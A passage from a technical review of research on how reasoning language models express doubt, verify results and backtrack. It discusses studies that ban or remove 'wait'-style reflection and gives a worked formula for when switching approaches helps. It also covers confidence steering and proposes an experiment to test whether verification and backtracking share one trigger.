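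Attention lets later tokens draw on activations computed at earlier ones, so doubt can affect later reasoning even if the model doesn't write it down. Writing it down probably makes it easier for the model to use.

On this account, "wait" is only one way to express doubt, and "is that step correct?" would work as well. A model can also express doubt without acting on it. One of Kim and colleagues' examples, "Wait, 2023 is 7 multiplied by 17 squared, right?", expresses uncertainty about a fact without changing the approach. A model can write many such lines and rarely correct anything, so the low correction rates don't refute the argument. But the argument would also fit high rates, so the low ones don't support it either, and it needs another kind of evidence.

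### Experiments on written doubt

Kim and colleagues measured how much a model's activations at each point reveal about the correct answer. On one AIME problem, both Qwen3-8B-Base and a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces began with incorrect reasoning. The measure soon fell almost to zero in the base model, which never corrected its mistake. It stayed higher in the fine-tuned model, which wrote lines like "Wait, let me check" and eventually corrected itself. The measure peaked at phrases that evaluated the reasoning, but not at words like "hmm" without an evaluation. This result fits the theory well, but it comes from a single problem.

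They also blocked 13 words, including "wait", "perhaps", "might" and "check", in two models distilled from R1. Performance fell by 25% in the 32-billion-parameter model and by 19% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues found much smaller losses with their own ban.

The difference may be due to the models, since Wang and colleagues tested ones that had been through reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues also blocked more expressions of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", "seems" and "guess", which left the models fewer ways to express doubt. Even so, the distilled models found other ways and kept much of their performance.

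The timing of doubt seems to matter. Inserting "Wait" just before Qwen3-14B-Base's final answer didn't help, but showing the model two examples with doubt throughout the reasoning improved its performance substantially. A late prompt did help when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro let a model finish its answer, then asked again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. This raised accuracy on MATH500 by 8.41 points when the model had been uncertain. A full sentence and a new attempt give the model more opportunity to change its answer than a single word at the end.

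Kim and colleagues' most striking results come from training. They started with 800 reasoning traces that contain "wait" an average of 77 times each. Either the teacher or the student model then rewrote the solutions, using the original traces as hints. This kept the reasoning correct but removed the doubt. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME after training on each version.

| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
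|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Original traces | 26.7% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Rewritten by teacher | 6.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | – |
| Rewritten by student | 3.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 23.3% |

Two models did far better with the original traces than with the rewritten ones, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model lost most of its ability after training on solutions that expressed no doubt. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but a fall from 80.0% to 23.3% is 17 problems out of 30.

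By contrast, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance collapsed when it was trained on the original traces. Kim and colleagues point out that this model assigned words like "wait" an extremely low probability before training, and suggest that it couldn't learn a style so different from its own.

The missing doubt may not have caused the losses. A writer who already has the solution also leaves out the search, including the false starts, the comparisons between methods and the reasons for choosing one. A student model trained on such solutions learns to skip the search, which is a bad habit on problems it can't yet solve. A fairer test would keep the search and remove only the statements of uncertainty.

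### When changing approach helps

Doubt can also lead a model to try another method. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, worked out when this is a good idea. In their model, there are several approaches to a problem. The reasoner picks approach i with probability πᵢ, and an attempt with that approach succeeds with probability θᵢ. If the first attempt fails, the reasoner makes one more. It changes to another approach, picked at random, with probability ρ, and otherwise tries the same one again. Compared with never switching, the chance of success changes by

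ρ Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ)

where θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. The product πᵢ(1 − θᵢ) is the probability of choosing approach i and failing with it. The last bracket is what the reasoner then gains or loses by moving elsewhere.

Suppose there are two approaches, A and B. The model chooses A with probability 0.7, and A works 20% of the time. It chooses B with probability 0.3, and B works 60% of the time.

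- Leaving A after a failure contributes 0.7 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.224.
- Leaving B after a failure contributes 0.3 × 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.048.

The sum is 0.224 − 0.048 = 0.176, so switching helps. A model that always switches after a failure solves the problem in two attempts 68.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for one that never switches.

Switching becomes less useful as the model gets better at choosing its first approach. If it chose B 90% of the time, the sum would be 0.032 − 0.144 = −0.112, and switching would do harm. With these success rates, switching breaks even when the model chooses B two-thirds of the time. Switching can therefore help even a model that usually starts with the better approach, because a failure makes it more likely that the model started with the worse one.

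The formula assumes that the model can detect when an attempt has failed, and that the failure doesn't affect the next attempt. Models often miss their own errors, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that failed attempts do affect later ones. Choraria and colleagues didn't test the condition on real traces, because it is hard to tell a genuine change of approach from a "wait" that produces none.

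It also matters which step the model treats as wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) analyses a reasoner that, after each failure, picks one step as the error and makes it less likely. If it picks only from the second half of an n-step solution for as long as it can find wrong steps there, a wrong first step can remain through 2^(n/2) failed attempts, or 1,024 for a 20-step solution. This is a worst case, but Yang and colleagues saw something similar in models that carefully rechecked their latest lines while solving the wrong problem.

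### Reversing an answer without words

A model can also change its answer without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by passing its activations through the same group of layers repeatedly. Its training makes it possible to read off an answer after every pass. They gave it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and tracked its preferred answer over 30 passes.

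The model reversed its answer in 32% of cases, meaning that it preferred one answer for at least three passes in a row, then another for at least three, and ended with the new one. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, it first settled on "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm".

Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal. This is probably a relative difference, about 52% against 39%, since 52% of reversals ended on the correct answer. The correlation doesn't show that reversals improve accuracy, because questions with a tempting wrong option may produce many reversals and still be fairly easy for the model to get right eventually.

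In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their categories cover only the three wrong options, so chance would be about a third. They don't report how often the model abandoned a correct answer, so we can't judge whether reversals help overall.

Still, the result qualifies Kim and colleagues' claim that doubt has to be in words to be useful. Huginn needs another round of computation that uses the result of the last one, and its loop provides that. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it gets another round mainly by writing.

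### Rare rescues and a small average cost

Kang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B show how three easily confused claims can all be true: a burst of checking can correct a wrong answer, it usually doesn't, and removing it lowers accuracy only slightly on average.

Averaged over the five problem sets, the model's first answer is right on about 81 problems out of 100, and its final answer is right on about 85. It states 5.4 candidate answers per trace, so it makes roughly 440 reflections after its first answers to those 100 problems. If no reflection spoiled a right answer, three or four of the 440 corrected a wrong one, which is less than 1%. If reflections spoiled two right answers, they corrected five or six wrong ones. Almost every reflection could be removed without changing a result, but removing all of them would leave three or four fewer right answers per 100 problems.

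Few answers go from wrong to right during self-checking, partly because most first answers are already right. When the first answer is wrong, the model has to doubt it, find the faulty step and reach a new answer while the wrong attempt is still in the text, and it can fail at any of these.

The small losses from removing self-checks also depend on what researchers remove. A model banned from writing "wait" can still check itself using different words. Stopping at the first candidate answer keeps all the doubt written before it, along with whatever the model learned from reflective text in training. Kim and colleagues' rewritten traces come closest to removing doubt altogether, and the losses were largest with those traces.

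An average loss in accuracy also doesn't show how much checking matters on a particular problem. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on the 2025 AIME. Kang and colleagues tried to keep the useful checks by training a second small model to predict, from the problem alone, whether a trace would contain a corrected answer. If so, they let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate. This recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy and still saved 24.5% of the tokens, so the need for checking is at least partly predictable before the model starts writing.

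## Whether verification and backtracking share one trigger

Verification and backtracking seem to share at least one cause, since steering a model's confidence changes how often it does each. They could still have separate triggers that both respond to confidence. Many studies that might settle the question group both behaviours under one label.

### The two hypotheses

According to the one-trigger hypothesis, an internal alarm makes the model start a check. The model backtracks if the check finds a fault and carries on if it doesn't. In the base 7 example, the alarm would prompt the model to write "Wait, this is base 7", and the model would then redo the sum because the check had ruled out 9.

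According to the two-trigger hypothesis, the model routinely checks a result after stating it, whether or not anything looks wrong. Backtracking is triggered separately by signs of a bad path, so it can begin in the middle of a derivation, before there is a result to check. A routine check can also lead to backtracking if it uncovers an error.

| | One trigger | Two triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Checks after a correct result | Only after a false alarm | Routine |
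| An error in the middle of the working | More checks, some of which lead to backtracking | More backtracking, but few extra checks |
| Backtracking with no check before it | Rare | Common |
| Steering that raises confidence | Fewer checks and less backtracking, by similar proportions | Less backtracking, but about as many checks |

Mixtures are also possible. Luo and colleagues' agents checked nearly every solution, as if by routine, but their repairs depended on the results of those checks. So whether an alarm starts the checks is partly separate from whether backtracking needs a check.

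### Why so many checks find nothing

Because most steps are correct, even a fairly good error detector can go off mostly after correct ones, as the injected-error test by Kou and colleagues suggested. The finding by Long and colleagues that 85–95% of rechecks are confirmatory therefore doesn't establish that checking is routine.

If a proportion p of steps are wrong, the share of alarms that follow an error is

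p × HR / [p × HR + (1 − p) × FA]

where HR and FA are the hit and false-alarm rates. The table takes the rates for OLMo 3 after zero-RL, 73.7% and 25.4%, and compares such an alarm with a routine that starts checks equally often after wrong and correct steps.

| Steps that are wrong | Alarms that follow an error | Routine checks that follow an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 2% |
| 5% | 13% | 5% |
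| 10% | 24% | 10% |

If 5% of steps were wrong, at least 87% of checks would be confirmatory under the alarm and at least 95% under the routine. Long and colleagues' range covers both, so their result neither supports nor refutes an alarm that is sensitive to errors. Telling the two apart would also require knowing how many steps were wrong.

The later count by Long and colleagues is slightly more informative. They found that about 30% of rechecks were corrective. If checking were routine, about 30% of the checked steps would have to be wrong, even if every check of a wrong step succeeded. With the alarm, only about 13% would have to be wrong, which seems more plausible. But they discarded unclear cases, which could have changed the proportions.

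These calculations are only an illustration, because the hit and false-alarm rates come from one model and planted arithmetic errors, and they cover only "wait". If any revision marker counts, the sensitivity and criterion that Kou and colleagues report imply a hit rate of about 78% and a false-alarm rate of about 38%. With 5% of steps wrong, only about 10% of the alarms would then follow an error.

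Sampling settings may also matter. The same model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. At the lower temperature, 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

### "Wait" before and after the answer settles

The same word often serves different purposes at different points in a trace. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares its uses in two 32-billion-parameter models. One was distilled from R1 on about 800,000 examples, and the other, s1.1-32B, was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning traces.

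The researchers cut each trace off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the probabilities of the digits. If the correct answer was 113 and the model assigned its digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.68.

This probability often rose suddenly. Hwang and colleagues placed the jump where the average over four steps differed most from the average over the next four. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", where the model tends to reopen its reasoning with phrases like "Wait, but actually". A "wait" after the jump is a "recall", where the model tends to double-check what it has already worked out.

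The split fits the two-trigger hypothesis quite well, because the correct answer is already probable after the jump, so the checks there look routine. But an error signal that also fires after a quarter of correct steps would produce many checks after the jump too.

The labels are weaker evidence than they sound, because they depend only on position. A routine double-check counts as a rethink if it comes before the jump. So does "Wait, that's interesting", which may just continue the current line of thought. The jump also depends on the correct answer, so the method is of little use for studying checking in traces that never reach that answer. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational.

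An early "wait" doesn't always help. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as the distilled model, but the distilled model's were about four times as likely to be followed within 384 tokens by a rise of more than 80% in the answer's probability. s1.1-32B seems to have learned from its smaller training set to write "wait" before the answer settles, but not to use it well.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some evidence that early doubt is more useful than late doubt. When they steered Olmo 3 towards high confidence from the first token, its accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When they started steering only after 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 79.2%. The pattern didn't hold for the distilled model, which did worse on the same problems when steering was delayed than when it began at the first token.

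### Checks the model nearly skipped

Some checks begin where the model could easily have continued instead. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied reflections that only affirm what the model has already written. The researchers generated solutions to 500 mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Another language model then picked out the reflective steps and judged which were self-affirming, with an accuracy of 80.6% on a hand-labelled test set.

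One problem is to count the ways to shelve 3 maths books and 5 English books with each subject kept together. At one point, the model arrives at 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and writes "Yes, that's correct." The right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. Liu and colleagues found that self-affirming reflections usually follow correct steps, but a model can also affirm a mistake.

The researchers restarted this trace four times from where the reflection began. The model wrote "Wait" in only one continuation and restated the product in the other three. All four continuations from an earlier point in the same trace began with a double-check.

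Across the dataset, the model similarly gave a lower probability, on average, to the first word of a self-affirming reflection than to the first word of other reflections. Just before a self-affirming reflection, its probability was often split between checking and moving on.

A single trigger that varies in strength could explain this. A weak trigger would make "wait" fairly probable and usually lead to no change, while a strong one would make "wait" nearly certain. Two triggers could also explain it, with a weak routine producing the affirming checks and a stronger signal producing the rest. The comparison can't decide between these explanations because its "other" category includes every reflection that doesn't affirm the earlier text, not just backtracking.

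Some checks may start without a specific trigger. If the model had a 25% chance of writing "wait" after each of 20 results, it would start five checks on average, even if its internal state were the same each time. Random sampling alone would determine which results it checked. For such checks, it makes more sense to ask why the probability is 25% than what happened just before a particular "wait".

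Liu and colleagues also blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. This shortened five models' responses by 8–19% and left their accuracy nearly unchanged. The probabilities for the two kinds of reflection overlap, so the block probably removed some useful checks too. However, the models could still begin necessary reflections with other words.

### What happens to one when researchers steer the other

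A more direct test would be to find one direction for verification and another for backtracking, steer the model along each in turn, and count both behaviours each time. Two studies come close to this.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* extracted separate directions for backtracking and for expressing uncertainty. In the two models it compared, these directions had a moderate positive cosine similarity, higher than that of most other pairs of behaviours. The paper still concludes that they are "fundamentally different mechanisms", but its steering results don't establish this. They show only how each direction affects the behaviour it was extracted for, and steering the uncertainty direction might also have changed backtracking.

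The study also has no category for verification; the closest is testing an idea on examples. Its directions average activations over the token just before a labelled passage and up to ten tokens of the passage itself, so they may represent backtracking already under way more than what triggers it.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, compared two categories much closer to verification and backtracking. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single model, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. GPT-5 labelled steps as reflection if they checked earlier reasoning and expressed uncertainty, and as backtracking if they switched to another approach. The features for reflection and backtracking overlapped considerably, and both were easier to separate from the features for all other steps than from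 each other.

Before steering, Zhang and colleagues removed the features that were strongly active in both behaviours. This makes sense for controlling one behaviour at a time, but it removes the features most likely to belong to a shared trigger. On the 2025 AIME, steering with the remaining reflection features changed the number of reflective steps from 90.5 to 58.6 at the strongest negative setting and 166.9 at the strongest positive setting. The team doesn't report how much the reflection direction changed backtracking, or how much the backtracking direction changed reflection.

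They do report both counts for a third direction. They chose it because it made the model's next word more predictable, and they interpret it as confidence. The table shows the average number of steps of each kind before and after steering reduced them. KnowLogic is a set of logic problems based on everyday knowledge.

| Problems | Reflection | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 90.5 → 33.8 (−63%) | 35.5 → 5.9 (−83%) |
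| GPQA | 53.2 → 37.3 (−30%) | 11.8 → 6.9 (−42%) |
| KnowLogic | 35.6 → 20.0 (−44%) | 5.4 → 3.5 (−35%) |

Steering in the opposite direction raised the counts of both verification and backtracking on GPQA and KnowLogic. This is the best evidence that the two behaviours share a cause. It also counts against a version of the two-trigger hypothesis in which checking is purely routine, regardless of the model's confidence.

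This result is weaker evidence for a single trigger. If one trigger started every check and a fixed share of checks led to backtracking, the reflection and backtracking counts should fall by the same percentage. Backtracking fell more on two benchmarks, and reflection fell more on the third. Perhaps confidence also makes a check less likely to find an error, which would reduce backtracking further, but that doesn't explain the third benchmark.

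The counts also depend on length, since a shorter response has less room for either behaviour. A direction that makes the next word more predictable may suppress "wait" and "alternatively" simply because models tend to write them where several continuations are likely.

### One name for two behaviours

Many studies of "backtracking" can't show whether it shares a trigger with verification, because their measures count both. The phrase list Jiang and colleagues used in their value-axis experiments, for example, includes "Let me recheck" as well as "I made a mistake". Steering towards low value increased backtracking by this measure, but the model may have been checking more, changing course more, or both.

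Some labelling schemes separate verification from backtracking. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses "verification" only for testing a result and "backtracking" for changing approach after a failure. *ReJump* (2025) counts backtracking only when the model explicitly gives up on an approach and starts a new one. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) represents a trace as a network in which one kind of link marks verification and another connects a failed strategy to its replacement.

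| Work | What counts as backtracking | How it treats a check that finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Any of 13 phrases, including "wait" | As backtracking, if it contains a listed phrase |
| Ward and colleagues | The share of words that are "wait" or "hmm" | As backtracking, if it contains either word |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Revisiting earlier steps, including "let me check" | As backtracking |
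| Zhang and colleagues | Switching to an alternative strategy | As reflection |
| *Apriel-Reasoner* | Abandoning a failed line and changing course | As verification |
| Cui and Ye | A lasting change in the preferred answer | Not counted |

Some studies treat the word "wait" as a sign of backtracking, but Zhang and colleagues included it among the reflection keywords they used to test their labels. Ward and colleagues compared their word count with judgments from GPT-4o and humans, and found it acceptable for their purposes. But a measure can show that steering increases self-checking without showing which kind increased.

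Cheng and colleagues measured backtracking words, such as "wait", that came straight after a proposed answer. In 84–89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, which it typically stated five to nine times, so most of these words must have led to checks that did not change the answer. The confidence direction that changed the words' probability was therefore mostly changing verification rather than backtracking.

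Rewriting the answer sentence to sound confident hardly changed the probability of a backtracking word in two of the three models, while steering the model's internal confidence reduced it sharply. This makes checking after an answer look less like pure routine. The text still had some influence, because all three models became more likely to finish thinking soon after Cheng and colleagues added a neutral sentence that repeated the answer. The models may have learned to restate their answer and then stop.

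Other findings are also hard to assign to one hypothesis. Troitskii and colleagues found different features for restarting and for double-checking, but those features affect both the decision to reconsider and what the model does afterward. The four-part circuit in *Backtracking is Decorative* concerns changes of course, so it is unclear whether ordinary checks use the same gate.

### An experiment that could decide it

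Researchers could test the hypotheses by combining existing methods. In a model's own solutions, they would choose some places just after a stated result and others in the middle of a derivation. At each place they would prepare a correct version and a version with an error, and have the model continue many times from each. Some of the errors should come from the model's own failed attempts, because planted errors are easier to notice.

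Annotators would then label the first reflective step in each continuation as verification or backtracking, without knowing which version the model had received. They would judge the step by what it does and ignore whether it opens with "wait". If a language model did the labelling, the researchers would need to test it separately on each behaviour. They could also make the reasoning model answer before and after each step, as Hwang and colleagues did, to see whether its answer had changed.

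The team would repeat all this while steering towards high and low confidence, with a random direction of the same size as a control. They should stop steering when the check begins, because steering during the check could also affect whether it finds a fault, and a single trigger might then look like two.

Suppose that, without steering, the model checks its work after 74% of errors and half of those checks lead to backtracking, so backtracking follows 37% of errors. If one trigger starts both, steering that halves the trigger's effect should reduce checking to 37% of errors and backtracking to about 18%, and half of the checks should still lead to backtracking. If the triggers are separate, the same steering might halve the backtracking that begins without a check and leave checking near 74%.

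Backtracking that starts in the middle of a derivation, with no check before it, would be the hardest result to explain if verification and backtracking share one trigger. The model might still have checked internally without writing anything, which is plausible given the silent recoveries that Phan and colleagues found. Researchers could test for a shared trigger by training one probe to predict the start of verification and another to predict the start of backtracking, then trying each on the other behaviour. If the trigger is shared, each probe should work nearly as well on both behaviours, even after the researchers match the examples for wording and position in the trace.
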